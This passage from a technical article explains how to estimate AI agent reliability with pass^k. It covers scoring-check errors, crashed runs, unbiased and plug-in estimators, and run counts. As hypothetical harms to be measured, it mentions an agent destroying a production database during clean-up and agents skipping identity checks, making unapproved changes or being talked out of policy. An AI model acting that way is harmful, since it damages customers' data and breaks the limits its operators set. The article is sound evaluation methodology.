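Neither of the two scores behind these findings can replace pass^k. The consistency score for a task is (2 × pass rate − 1)², so an agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, while one that passes four of five gets 0.36. The rewording score is the average success rate with new wording divided by the average with the original wording. It can equal 1 even if the agent does better on some tasks and worse on others. To measure how often an agent handles a request however customers phrase it, the evaluator should word each run of a task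 differently and count the passes for that task. Someone should read the new wordings first, because one that omits a detail changes the task.

Trials should also vary the environment and the order of events if these vary in deployment. An email may arrive before or after the agent checks the inbox, and a search may return the same results in a different order. In the desktop study, the researchers made cosmetic changes between runs to the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^3 of 61.2% on three identical desktops and 55.7% when the desktops differed. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was within the noise, and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the relevant figure is 61.2% if the agent always works on the same virtual machine and 55.7% if it helps employees on their own computers.

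Every run should use the deployed system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each request. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten programming problems with two agent names in the system prompt, running each problem eight times under each name (*Beyond Pass@k*). Its pass@5 was 98.8% under one name and 79.3% under the other. Ten problems are too few to show that the name caused the whole difference, but an evaluator who uses a different system prompt may be testing a different agent from the one deployed.

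### Errors in the check

The check that scores a run can be wrong in two ways. Let a be the probability that it fails a good run, and b the probability that it passes a bad one. The measured pass rate is then

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

and the evaluation reports q^k instead of p^k. For a perfect agent, p = 1 and q = 1 − a, so any score below 100% comes from the check alone:

| Good runs that the check wrongly fails | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
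|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
| 2% | 94.1% | 85.1% | 66.8% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 85.7% | 66.3% | 35.8% | 0.6% |

A 2% error rate hardly matters for an average success rate, but it holds a perfect agent to about 67% at k = 20.

Rare harms need an even more accurate check. The server agent that destroys the database once in 1,000 clean-ups has a 33% chance of getting through a year of 1,095 clean-ups without doing so. If the check missed half of the losses, perhaps because it looks for the database's files without opening them, the estimate would be 58%. If it instead raised a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless runs, the estimate would be 11%. The check's error rate therefore has to be well below the harm rate being measured.

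The table assumes that errors occur at random across runs. If the 2% wrong-failure rate instead comes from wrong answer keys on 2% of the tasks, a perfect agent scores 98% at every k. Per-task results help distinguish these cases, because a wrong answer key usually makes a task fail in every run, while an unstable check makes it fail occasionally.

Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, including wrong keys and ambiguous instructions. Success rates were clearly higher on the remaining tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve. One would expect this if many of the faulty tasks had been failing every time.

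Occasional failures are harder to judge, since they may come from the agent or from an error in the check. If a perfect agent runs each of 100 tasks 20 times and the check wrongly fails 2% of the runs, about 40 runs will fail, spread over about 33 tasks. About 27 of those tasks will score zero on pass^20 because of a single wrong failure. The evaluator should read the failed runs of every task that failed only once or twice, which in this example is at most about 40 of the 2,000 runs.

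When the check turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should correct it and score all the runs again. Changing only the wrong failures to passes inflates the score, because the wrong passes stay as they are. Reading the failed runs won't reveal wrong passes. To find those, the evaluator can damage a copy of the environment, for instance by emptying its copy of the production database, and see whether the check reports a failure.

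Ambiguous instructions can make an agent look unreliable. In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, which is a reasonable reading, but the check required a change to the default for all documents. An agent that varies between these readings will pass some runs and fail others. In another task, the user wants five addresses saved in a document, but the check accepts only a document with exactly three entries. The agents failed all three runs, then passed all three after the instruction was changed to ask for three addresses.

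To measure the effect across the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions using each check's code. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. Some of this gain probably came from extra help rather than clearer wording. For example, the new instruction for adding a researcher to a spreadsheet gave the web address of his profile and explained where to find each value. The researchers also corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial.

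Clearer instructions are the right fix when the deployed agent will receive precise instructions. If its users will be vague, the test should keep the vague wording, and either the check should accept every reasonable reading or a simulated user should answer the agent's questions.

### Crashed and timed-out runs

Some runs end without a proper result because a server fails, the time limit expires or the test software crashes. Wang and colleagues searched Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of one system's 58 failed runs (45%), the run crashed after the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent that directed the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of the 25. Because the collection includes only failed runs, 45% is not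 the system's overall crash rate. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting such runs separately from the agents' own errors.

Counting crashes as failures changes what the score measures. If the agent passes 99% of the runs that finish, and 1% of runs crash at random, then at k = 20:

- the chance that the agent succeeds every time, provided that nothing crashes, is 0.99^20, or 82%
- the chance that the agent succeeds every time and nothing crashes is (0.99 × 0.99)^20, or 67%

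A company comparing two models on its own servers needs the 82% score, while a company buying the whole service needs the 67% score, because a failure affects its customers whichever part caused it.

Leaving out the crashed runs gives a fair estimate of the agent's own p only if crashes are unrelated to how the run was going. Timeouts rarely meet this condition, since an agent that is stuck takes longer. Suppose an agent passes 75% of its runs, fails 10% and runs out of time in 15%. Its pass^8 is 10% if timeouts count as failures and 37% if the evaluator leaves them out. Content-filter crashes are also unlikely to be random, because they depend on what the agent has written.

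If a problem during a run would also occur in deployment, the run should count, scored by the result the customer would get. If the test equipment caused the problem, as when the evaluator's disk is full, the evaluator should repeat the run. The time limit and the rules for retrying failed requests should also match the deployed system. Rabanser and colleagues allowed up to three retries for temporary failures of the model's server, and limited each run to five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA.

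A repeated run should start from a fresh environment, because resuming the old one can repeat actions that the agent has already completed. Wang and colleagues cite cases where restored agents issued payments again. Because it is tempting to blame the equipment for an inconvenient failure, the evaluator should decide what counts as a crash before seeing any results and publish the number of crashes.

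### Harm avoided and task completed

For destructive actions, the evaluator needs to check both that the task was done and that nothing important was damaged. In the server clean-up, it should check that enough disk space is free and that the production database is intact. Checking only disk space would be dangerous, because an agent that deleted the database would free a lot of space and be scored as successful.

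The two checks give very different curves. Suppose agent A frees enough space in 90% of runs and destroys the database in 0.1% of them. Agent B often stops to ask for permission, so it frees enough space in only 70% of runs but destroys the database in 0.01%.

| k | A completes every time | B completes every time | A never does harm | B never does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
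| 10 | 34.9% | 2.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | <0.1% | <0.1% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,095 | <0.1% | <0.1% | 33.4% | 89.6% |

Agent A looks better on completed tasks, while agent B is far safer over a year. A single check for "completed without harm" would hide this difference, because ordinary failures are so much more common than lost databases that the combined score would almost equal the completion score. At k = 1,095, the completion score would be near zero for both agents, which isn't useful because engineers can rerun an unfinished clean-up.

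An agent that does nothing gets a harm score of 100% at every k, so the evaluator should report the harm score next to the completion rate. Wang and colleagues also distinguish safe termination, in which the agent gives up or passes the task to a person in a way the instructions allow. Counting these runs separately shows whether an agent is safe because it acts carefully or because it rarely acts.

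The evaluator should also apply the harm check to crashed runs. If the agent deleted the database and then ran out of time, the evaluator should still count the harm.

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues looked for harm separately from success by having GPT-4o read the full record of each run. It checked whether the agent had made changes the customer hadn't approved, processed the wrong amount of money, skipped identity checks or let a customer talk it out of a policy. The most common violation was a wrong amount. Reading the record catches mistakes that the final state of the database doesn't show, but a language model also makes scoring errors, and their effect on the score grows with k, as it does for any other scoring error.

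Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

### Unit tests are not runs

A coding task may have ten unit tests, and the agent's code has to pass all of them for the run to pass. Jiang and colleagues point out that some evaluation software mistakenly uses the number of unit tests in the pass@k formula instead of the number of runs.

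They give an example in which two agents each make one run. The first agent's code passes four of ten tests, and the second's passes two of five. Both runs fail, and one run per agent is far too few to estimate pass@5. The mistaken calculation counts the groups of five tests that contain at least one pass. For the first agent, 246 of the 252 possible groups do, which gives a score of 97.6%. The second agent has fewer tests but scores higher, at 100%, because its only possible group contains two passes.

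In a simulation with ten tasks, three artificial agents and eight runs per task, the mistaken pass@5 was between 96% and 98%, while the correct values were between 0% and 12.5%. The simulated agents rarely passed a whole task, so the gap for real agents may be smaller. Claude Code showed the same kind of difference in a small test on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, where its code passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

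The same mistake, treating the tests in one run as separate trials, is less obvious with pass^k because the results look more believable. If one run passes nine of ten tests, half of the possible groups of five tests contain only passes, so a failed run gets a pass^5 of 50%. If one run passes all ten tests, the formula gives 100%, even if the agent would fail half of its other runs. All ten tests check the same code, so they can't show what the agent would write on another attempt.

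Jiang and colleagues propose reliability@k, a score that corrects the counting. In it, n is the number of runs and c is the number that passed every test. Despite its name, the score is still pass@k, not pass^k.

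## Estimating pass^k from n runs

For each task, the evaluator knows n, the number of runs that count, and c, the number of those that passed. The true p is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate p^k from these counts. The unbiased estimate is the fraction of all groups of k runs, chosen from the n, in which every run passed. The plug-in estimate replaces p with c/n, giving (c/n)^k. The two estimates can differ several-fold for a single task, and for a whole benchmark they can differ by enough to change a ranking.

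### Counting groups of k runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and fails only on the third run. To estimate pass^2, the evaluator lists every pair of runs: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 4. Both runs pass in three of the six pairs, so the estimate is 50%.

The same count works for any k up to n. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n,k) groups of k runs, and C(c,k) of them contain only passes, so

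estimate of pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

The estimate is zero when c is smaller than k, because no group of k passes exists. Yao and colleagues published this formula together with the score itself. Cancelling the common factors gives a version that is easier to compute when n is large:

c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

The estimate of pass^k is the probability that k runs drawn at random from the n, without replacement, all pass.

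The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly p^k. It is the average of the groups' scores, where a group scores 1 if all its runs passed and 0 otherwise. Each group consists of k independent runs, so it scores 1 with probability p^k, and its expected score is p^k. The average of the scores therefore has the same expected value. This holds even though the groups overlap and their scores are correlated, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on one another.

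Adding up the possible values of c gives the same result. The number of passes equals c with probability C(n,c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c), so the average of the estimate is the sum over c of

C(c,k) / C(n,k) × C(n,c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c)

Choosing c runs out of n and then k of those c gives the same combinations as choosing the k first and the other c − k from the remaining n − k, so C(n,c) × C(c,k) = C(n,k) × C(n−k,c−k). Substituting this cancels C(n,k) and lets us factor p^k out of the sum. The remaining terms are the probabilities of c − k passes in n − k runs, which add up to 1 over all values of c.

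This estimate is a U-statistic, with U for unbiased. A U-statistic is the average answer to a question about k observations, such as "did all k runs pass?", over every group of k observations in the sample. Milletarì and Kundu trace U-statistics to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding.

Pass@k has a mirror formula, which Chen and colleagues used for Codex. A group of k runs contains at least one pass unless all k come from the n − c failures, so

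estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

### Three tasks worked through

Suppose an agent runs each of three tasks ten times and passes 10, 9 and 5 of those runs, respectively. For each task, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs.

| Passes in 10 runs | Groups of three with only passes | Unbiased estimate of pass^3 | Plug-in estimate, (c/n)^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1 | 1 |
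| 9 | 84 | 0.70 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 0.594 | 0.618 |

The unbiased estimate for the benchmark is 0.594, and the plug-in estimate is 0.618. For every task, the plug-in estimate is at least as high as the unbiased one, because the unbiased estimate multiplies c/n by (c − 1)/(n − 1) and so on, and none of these later factors exceeds c/n. The two are equal only when k = 1 or when the agent passed all its runs or none.

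Pooling the runs gives a third figure of 0.512, which is the cube of the agent's overall pass rate (24 of 30, or 0.8). This estimates the chance of passing three randomly drawn tasks with one attempt at each, so it underestimates pass^3.

The task with nine passes has a simple general form. If exactly one of n runs failed, that run belongs to a share k/n of all the groups, so the estimate is

1 − k/n

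One failure in 20 runs lowers a task's score from 100% to 85% at k = 3, 60% at k = 8 and 0% at k = 20. The corresponding plug-in estimates are 86%, 66% and 36%.

Tasks can have different numbers of runs. Each task's estimate uses its own n, and the average stays unbiased as long as every task has at least k runs. If crashes leave a task with fewer than k, the evaluator should run it more times rather than drop it, since tasks that crash often are probably different from the rest. An evaluator who weights tasks by their share of real requests can apply the same weights to the estimates.

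### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

The plug-in estimate seems natural, because c/n is an unbiased estimate of p. Raising it to a power introduces the bias. Take a task with p = 0.9 and let both n and k be 20. The true pass^20 is 0.9^20, or 12.2%. Repeated evaluations of this task would give the following results:

| Passes in 20 runs | How often this happens | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
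|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 27.0% | 35.8% | 0 |
| 18 | 28.5% | 12.2% | 0 |
| 17 | 19.0% | 3.9% | 0 |
| 16 or fewer | 13.3% | at most 1.2% | 0 |
| Average | | 26.2% | 12.2% |

For an agent with a true pass rate of 90%, the plug-in estimate of pass^20 from 20 runs averages more than twice the true value. The estimate is exactly right if the agent passes 18 runs. If it passes 19, the estimate is 24 points too high, but if it passes 17, the estimate is only 8 points too low, because p^k rises more steeply as p approaches 1. Lucky evaluations therefore raise the average by more than unlucky ones lower it.

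Milletarì and Kundu point out that (c/n)^k is the probability of drawing k passes from the n runs with replacement, so the same pass can count more than once. Twenty draws from 20 runs include only about 13 different runs on average. The plug-in estimate therefore comes out close to the chance of 13 passes in a row, which is 25% at p = 0.9, instead of the chance of 20.

This view also gives the size of the bias for k = 2. The two draws pick the same run with probability 1/n, and then both pass with probability p instead of p². The average of the plug-in estimate is therefore

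p² + p(1 − p)/n

so the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For larger k it starts out much bigger. In the example with p = 0.9 and k = 20, the plug-in estimate still averages 14.8% with 100 runs.

The bias also matters for rare harms. Suppose the hosting company tests its agent on 1,095 server clean-ups, as many as it runs in a year, and the agent destroys the database once in 1,000 clean-ups on average. The chance of a year without destroying the database is 33%, but the plug-in estimate averages about 50% over repeated tests of this size. If exactly one test run destroys the database, the plug-in estimate is 37%.

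Adding tasks doesn't remove the bias. Averaging over many tasks cancels random errors, but the plug-in estimate is biased upward on every task with p strictly between 0 and 1. A benchmark of 10,000 tasks, each with p = 0.9 and 20 runs, would report a pass^20 of about 26%, and the extra tasks would only make that wrong figure look more precise.

For pass@k the plug-in estimate is biased low because it can count the same observed run more than once, which gives the agent fewer than k separate chances to succeed. In *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025), Hanchung Lee works through a case with 3 passes in 10 runs. At k = 5 the plug-in estimate is 83.2% and the unbiased one is 91.7%. Lee attributes the difference to dependence between draws from a finite pool of runs. The unbiased formula does use dependent draws, but pass@k measures the outcome of k new runs, which are independent, so dependence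 does not explain the bias.

### Which estimate lies behind the Thinkingbox scores

The largest published set of all-of-k scores with a high k comes from Li and colleagues' Thinkingbox benchmark. Its tasks are set in five fictional businesses: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Each model ran each of the 507 tasks 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The agents ran at temperature 1.0, and GPT-5.4-mini played the customer or employee at temperature 0.3.

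Every run starts from a fresh copy of the business's records. Afterwards, a program compares the records with the one correct end state and fails the run if a change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply, for example whether it revealed confidential hotel information. On the other 477 tasks, an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes.

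According to the appendix, the published pass^20 figures are plug-in estimates. It also lists how many tasks each model passed in all 20 runs, which is enough to compute the unbiased estimate. With n = k = 20, each task has only one group of 20 runs, so it scores 1 if every run passed and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is then the share of tasks with 20 passes.

| Model | pass@1 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Unbiased pass^20 |
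|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.53% | 241 | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.62% | 128 | 25.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.00% | 82 | 16.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.36% | 102 | 20.12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.89% | 231 | 45.56% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.60% | 68 | 13.41% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.93% | 38 | 7.50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.75% | 44 | 8.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 6.01% | 18 | 3.55% |
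| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 4.60% | 16 | 3.16% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.2% | 4.75% | 14 | 2.76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 3.83% | 12 | 2.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.53% | 70 | 13.81% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 1.25% | 4 | 0.79% |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 0.72% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.2% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, pass@1 is 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pass^20 columns don't depend on these figures.)

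Kimi-K3's published score of 17.60% fits the plug-in formula. The score is equivalent to full marks on 89 tasks, but the model passed only 68 tasks in every run. The other 21 come from partial credit on the 408 tasks it passed in some runs and failed in others.

Claude Opus 5's published score of 47.53% is almost certainly the unbiased estimate, although the table's caption describes the whole column as plug-in. The score is exactly 241 out of 507, so it includes no contribution from the 160 tasks that the model passed in only some runs, on average 12 of 20. Just one task with 19 passes would have added 0.07 points to a plug-in score. The appendix doesn't give the number of passes on each task, so the plug-in score can only be approximated. For the other leading models, each partly passed task added between 0.05 and 0.08 of a task to the score. At that rate, Claude Opus 5's plug-in score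 would be about 49% to 50%.

Mixing estimators distorts comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 points in the published scores, but by 2.0 points when both use the unbiased estimator. Its score is 2.7 times Kimi-K3's as published and 3.5 times when both use the same estimator. With the unbiased estimator, the estimated chance that Kimi-K3 handles a request correctly the next 19 times after handling it correctly once falls from 31% to 23%.

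The plug-in estimate inflates the scores of inconsistent models the most. GPT-6 Astra passed either all or none of its runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, and the plug-in formula raises its score by 1.3 points. Kimi-K3 did so on 99 tasks, and the formula raises its score by 4.2 points, or almost a third. This bias undermines pass^k, which is meant to expose inconsistency. It also changes the order of some models. Kimi-K3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the published column and behind it in the unbiased one, though the two-task difference is too small to rank them either way.

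### The argument for the plug-in estimate

Li and colleagues give the unbiased formula in their appendix but don't use it because its estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k passes. On difficult tasks, a model that occasionally succeeds can therefore get the same score as one that never does. The plug-in estimate is above zero if at least one run passes.

In practice, the plug-in estimate also hardly distinguishes weak models. At k = 20, a task with 10 passes in 20 runs contributes 0.5^20, or about one millionth, so a model that passed every task exactly ten times would have a pass^20 of 0.0001%. The plug-in estimate's extra points come almost entirely from tasks with 16 to 19 passes, which are not the difficult ones. Four models passed no task all 20 times, and the plug-in estimate separates only Grok-4.3, at 0.72%, from the others. For comparing weak models, pass@1 or a smaller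 k works much better.

The zeros are also needed to offset overestimates on other tasks. If 100 tasks each have p = 0.9, their true pass^20 is 12%. With 20 runs per task, about 12 tasks will pass every run and score 100%, while the other 88 will score zero, so the average will be about 12%. The plug-in formula also gives the 12 tasks 100%, but it raises the zeros, including to 36% for each of the roughly 27 tasks with 19 passes, so its average is too high.

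No better formula could avoid the zeros and stay unbiased. Suppose that two estimates computed from c both average p^k for every p, and let d(c) be the difference between them. The average of d(c) is then zero for every p, so the sum over c of

d(c) × C(n,c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c)

is always zero. Dividing by (1 − p)^n and writing x for p/(1 − p) turns this into a polynomial in x with coefficients d(c) × C(n,c). A polynomial that is zero for every positive x has only zero coefficients, so d(c) is zero for every c and the two estimates are the same. Anyone who gives a task with fewer than k passes a score above zero therefore accepts a bias.

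Li and colleagues accept the same loss of detail for pass@20. They compute it with the unbiased formula, which at n = k = 20 gives full marks to any task the model passed at least once. They describe the difference between pass@20 and pass^20 as a gap between discovering a solution and reproducing it. For Kimi-K3 the published gap is 76 points (93.89% versus 17.60%), but it would be 80 points if both scores used the unbiased formula.

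The unbiased estimate has a weakness at k = n: a single failed run reduces a task's score to zero. Li and colleagues count server errors and other system errors as failures. o3-pro had 636 such runs, about 6% of the total, and counting them as failures lowers its pass@1 from 20.6% to 19.3%. Any task with one of these errors scores zero on the unbiased pass^20, so o3-pro's four perfect tasks partly reflect server reliability. Making more than k runs reduces both this effect and the random error of the estimate.

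### One task's estimate is not a probability

The zeros and ones average out over hundreds of tasks, but the estimate for a single task can be far off. For example, *AgentWorld* computes a pass^8 of 2.2% from 8 passes in 10 runs. The arithmetic is correct, since 1 of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains only passes, but 2.2% isn't the chance of satisfying eight users in a row, even if they all bring the same request.

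A 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row implies a per-run success rate p of about 0.62 (0.62^8 ≈ 2.2%), but the agent passed 80% of its runs. The plug-in estimate of 0.8^8, or 17%, is far more sensible for this agent.

The unbiased formula gives such a low number because with 10 runs and k = 8 it can produce only four values. For an agent whose true p is 0.8, they occur as follows:

| Passes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 |
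|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0 |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each row occurs, is 16.8%, which equals the true pass^8. But none of the four values is a reasonable estimate of the agent's chances, and nearly a third of evaluations would give a pass^8 of zero.

The plug-in estimate of 17% is also only a rough guess. An agent with p = 0.6 passes exactly 8 of 10 runs 12% of the time, and an agent with p = 0.95 does so 7% of the time, yet their chances of passing eight runs in a row are 1.7% and 66%. Another way to estimate the probability for one task is to average p^8 over all values of p, weighted by how well each one fits the result. If every p was equally plausible before the test, this gives 17.0% for 8 passes in 10. With 10 passes in 10, both the plug-in and unbiased estimates are 100%, but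 a perfect result doesn't establish that p is 1, as Milletarì and Kundu note.

The same problem affects one of *AgentWorld*'s experiments, which tested a customer-support agent with simulated customers of different personalities, using 16 runs for each combination of task and personality. When customers asked whether they could get a refund, the agent's pass rate was between 0.88 and 0.94 depending on the personality, which means it passed 14 or 15 of the 16 runs. Its pass^8 was between 0.23 and 0.50. That 27-point gap comes from one more failed run, which could easily be chance. For a single task or combination, the evaluator should publish the counts and keep the unbiased estimate for averages over many tasks.

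## How many runs a chosen k requires

The unbiased estimate is right on average, but a single evaluation can be far from the true score when n is close to k. An exact formula gives the typical error for one task. For a task with no failures, a simpler formula gives the number of runs needed to support a chosen score, which is usually far more than the 3 to 20 runs per task that benchmarks use.

### The spread of one task's estimate

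If the runs are independent, the variance of the unbiased estimate, as Milletarì and Kundu give it, is the sum over r from 1 to k of

C(k,r) × C(n−k,k−r) / C(n,k) × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

The estimate averages the results of all groups of k runs, and groups that share runs tend to pass or fail together. Two groups with r runs in common contain 2k − r different runs, so both pass with probability p^(2k−r). If they shared no runs, that probability would be p^(2k). The difference between the two probabilities is the covariance of the groups' results. The fraction in front of it is the probability that two groups chosen at random share exactly r runs.

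With four runs and k = 2, there are six pairs. Any given pair shares both runs with itself, one run with four other pairs, and no run with the last one. At p = 0.5 the variance is therefore

1/6 × (0.25 − 0.0625) + 4/6 × (0.125 − 0.0625) = 0.073

The standard deviation is 0.27, the square root of this variance. The true pass^2 is 0.25, so the typical error is about as large as the score.

When k equals n, there is only one group, and the formula reduces to p^k(1 − p^k). This is the variance of a single coin toss that lands heads with probability p^k, because the evaluator learns only whether all k runs passed.

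Extra runs help, but slowly. For a task with p = 0.9 and k = 8, the true score is 43%, and the estimate varies around it as follows:

| Runs (n) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 50 points |
| 10 | 42 points |
| 20 | 28 points |
| 50 | 17 points |
| 100 | 12 points |

For large n, the standard deviation is close to k × p^k × √((1 − p)/(p × n)), so halving it takes four times as many runs. Reducing it to 5 points for this task would take about 530 runs.

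The formula needs the true p, which is unknown, so Milletarì and Kundu use the observed pass rate c/n instead. This doesn't work for a task that passed every run, because the formula then gives an error of zero. These are the tasks a company would most like to rely on, so they need a different method.

### What a clean record supports

An agent with pass probability p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability p^n. If p^n is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise. An evaluator who sees one can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which p^n is less than 0.05. The smallest p left is 0.05^(1/n), and raising it to the power k gives the bound:

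pass^k is at least 0.05^(k/n)

With n = k, the bound is 5% for any k. Eight clean runs support only the claim that pass^8 is at least 5%, although the unbiased estimate is 100%. An agent with p = 0.69 passes eight runs in a row about one time in twenty, and its record is then indistinguishable from a perfect agent's.

Solving for n gives the number of clean runs that support a chosen score R:

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(R)

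This is about 4.3k runs for R = 0.5, 28k for 0.9, 58k for 0.95 and 298k for 0.99.

| k | Runs for 50% | Runs for 90% | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 86 | 176 | 895 |
| 8 | 35 | 228 | 468 | 2,385 |
| 20 | 87 | 569 | 1,169 | 5,962 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 5,841 | 29,808 |
| 1,095 | 4,733 | 31,135 | 63,953 | 326,390 |

These figures assume that no run fails. If some do, the evaluator can compute a lower confidence limit for p with the standard binomial method and raise it to the power k. The result is a valid lower limit for p^k because p^k increases with p. With 20 passes in 20 runs, the lower limit for pass^8 is 30%. With 19 passes, it is 14%, while the unbiased estimate is 60%.

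The bound is valid for a task that the evaluator picked before seeing the results, but it can fail badly for tasks picked because the agent passed every run. Suppose an agent passes each of 1,000 tasks half the time, and the evaluator runs each task eight times. The agent will pass all eight runs on about four tasks by luck. The bound puts pass^8 for those tasks at 5% or more, but the true value is 0.4%. A company that wants to deploy an agent only on tasks where it had a perfect record should run those tasks again and apply the bound to the new runs alone.

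### Proving that a destructive action is rare

The hosting company's agent clears space on servers 1,095 times a year. If the company tests it on 1,095 clean-ups and never loses a database, the test supports only a 5% chance of a year without a loss. To support a 90% chance, the company needs 31,135 clean-ups without a loss, and to support 99% it needs 326,390. At $0.61 a run, the price of a τ-bench retail run with GPT-4o, the two larger tests would cost about $19,000 and $199,000.

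An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing such a test. If it destroys the database once in 20,000 clean-ups, it has about a 95% chance of going a year without doing so, which is above the 90% target. But it has only a 21% chance of completing 31,135 test runs without a loss. An agent that destroys the database once in 100,000 clean-ups would pass the test 73% of the time.

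A plan that allows one loss is more forgiving but needs more runs, about 49,300 instead of 31,135 to support 90%. Before the test starts, the company has to choose the number of runs and the number of losses it will accept. If it extends the test after each loss until the numbers look good, the confidence is lower than 95%.

The test runs can cover many server layouts, as long as each layout gets the same number of runs. A clean record then gives an upper bound on the average harm probability across the layouts. It also gives a lower bound on the average chance of a harmless year, because the average of the powers is never below the power of the average. Individual layouts can still be dangerous. Suppose the agent is perfectly safe on 99 of 100 layouts but destroys the database once in 500 clean-ups on the other. With 311 runs per layout, the test would miss the problem 54% of the time. The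 average chance of a harmless year would still be about 99%, but companies with the bad layout would have an 11% chance.

### An average over many tasks

The average score over a benchmark is much steadier than the score on any one task, because the errors of different tasks partly cancel. Its uncertainty depends on whether the evaluator wants to make a claim about the tasks in the benchmark or about the wider population of tasks they came from, a distinction Milletarì and Kundu make.

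For the benchmark's own tasks, only the randomness of the runs matters. The variance of the average is the sum of the tasks' variances divided by T², where T is the number of tasks, and enough runs can make it as small as the evaluator likes. For tasks like them, there is also the luck of which tasks ended up in the benchmark. The variance is then

(variance of p^k between tasks + average variance from the runs) / T

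More runs reduce only the second term. Even if an evaluator knew p exactly for 20 tasks, the twenty-first could be very different.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the gap at k = 1 with 20 simulated tasks, whose pass probabilities they drew at random between 0 and 1. Over 20 runs per task, the average pass rate was 48%. Its standard error (the standard deviation of an average) was 7.3 points when they accounted for differences between tasks, and 2.5 points when they treated the 400 runs as separate tasks. Noise from the runs alone contributed 2.0 points. Adding runs to the same 20 tasks kept reducing the 2.5-point figure, but most of the 7.3 points remained.

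The claim about the benchmark's own tasks is enough for a company whose agent repeats a fixed set of scheduled jobs. A company whose customers make requests that no test covers needs the wider claim, which also assumes that the benchmark's tasks are independent draws from customers' requests. More runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The standard error for the wider interval is the standard deviation of the task estimates divided by √T, which covers both sources of variation. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 of 47.5% on the 507 Thinkingbox tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 52%.

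The narrower interval needs more runs per task. The variance of a task's estimate contains p^(2k), and an unbiased estimate of that takes at least 2k runs. If n is large enough, an unbiased estimate of the variance is

(C(c,k) / C(n,k))² − C(c,2k) / C(n,2k)

When each task is run exactly k times (n = k), as in most published scores, an evaluator can't separate run-to-run noise from differences between tasks without further assumptions.

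Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives the wider interval without a formula for the variance:

1. Compute the unbiased estimate of pass^k for every task.
2. Draw T tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the estimates of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

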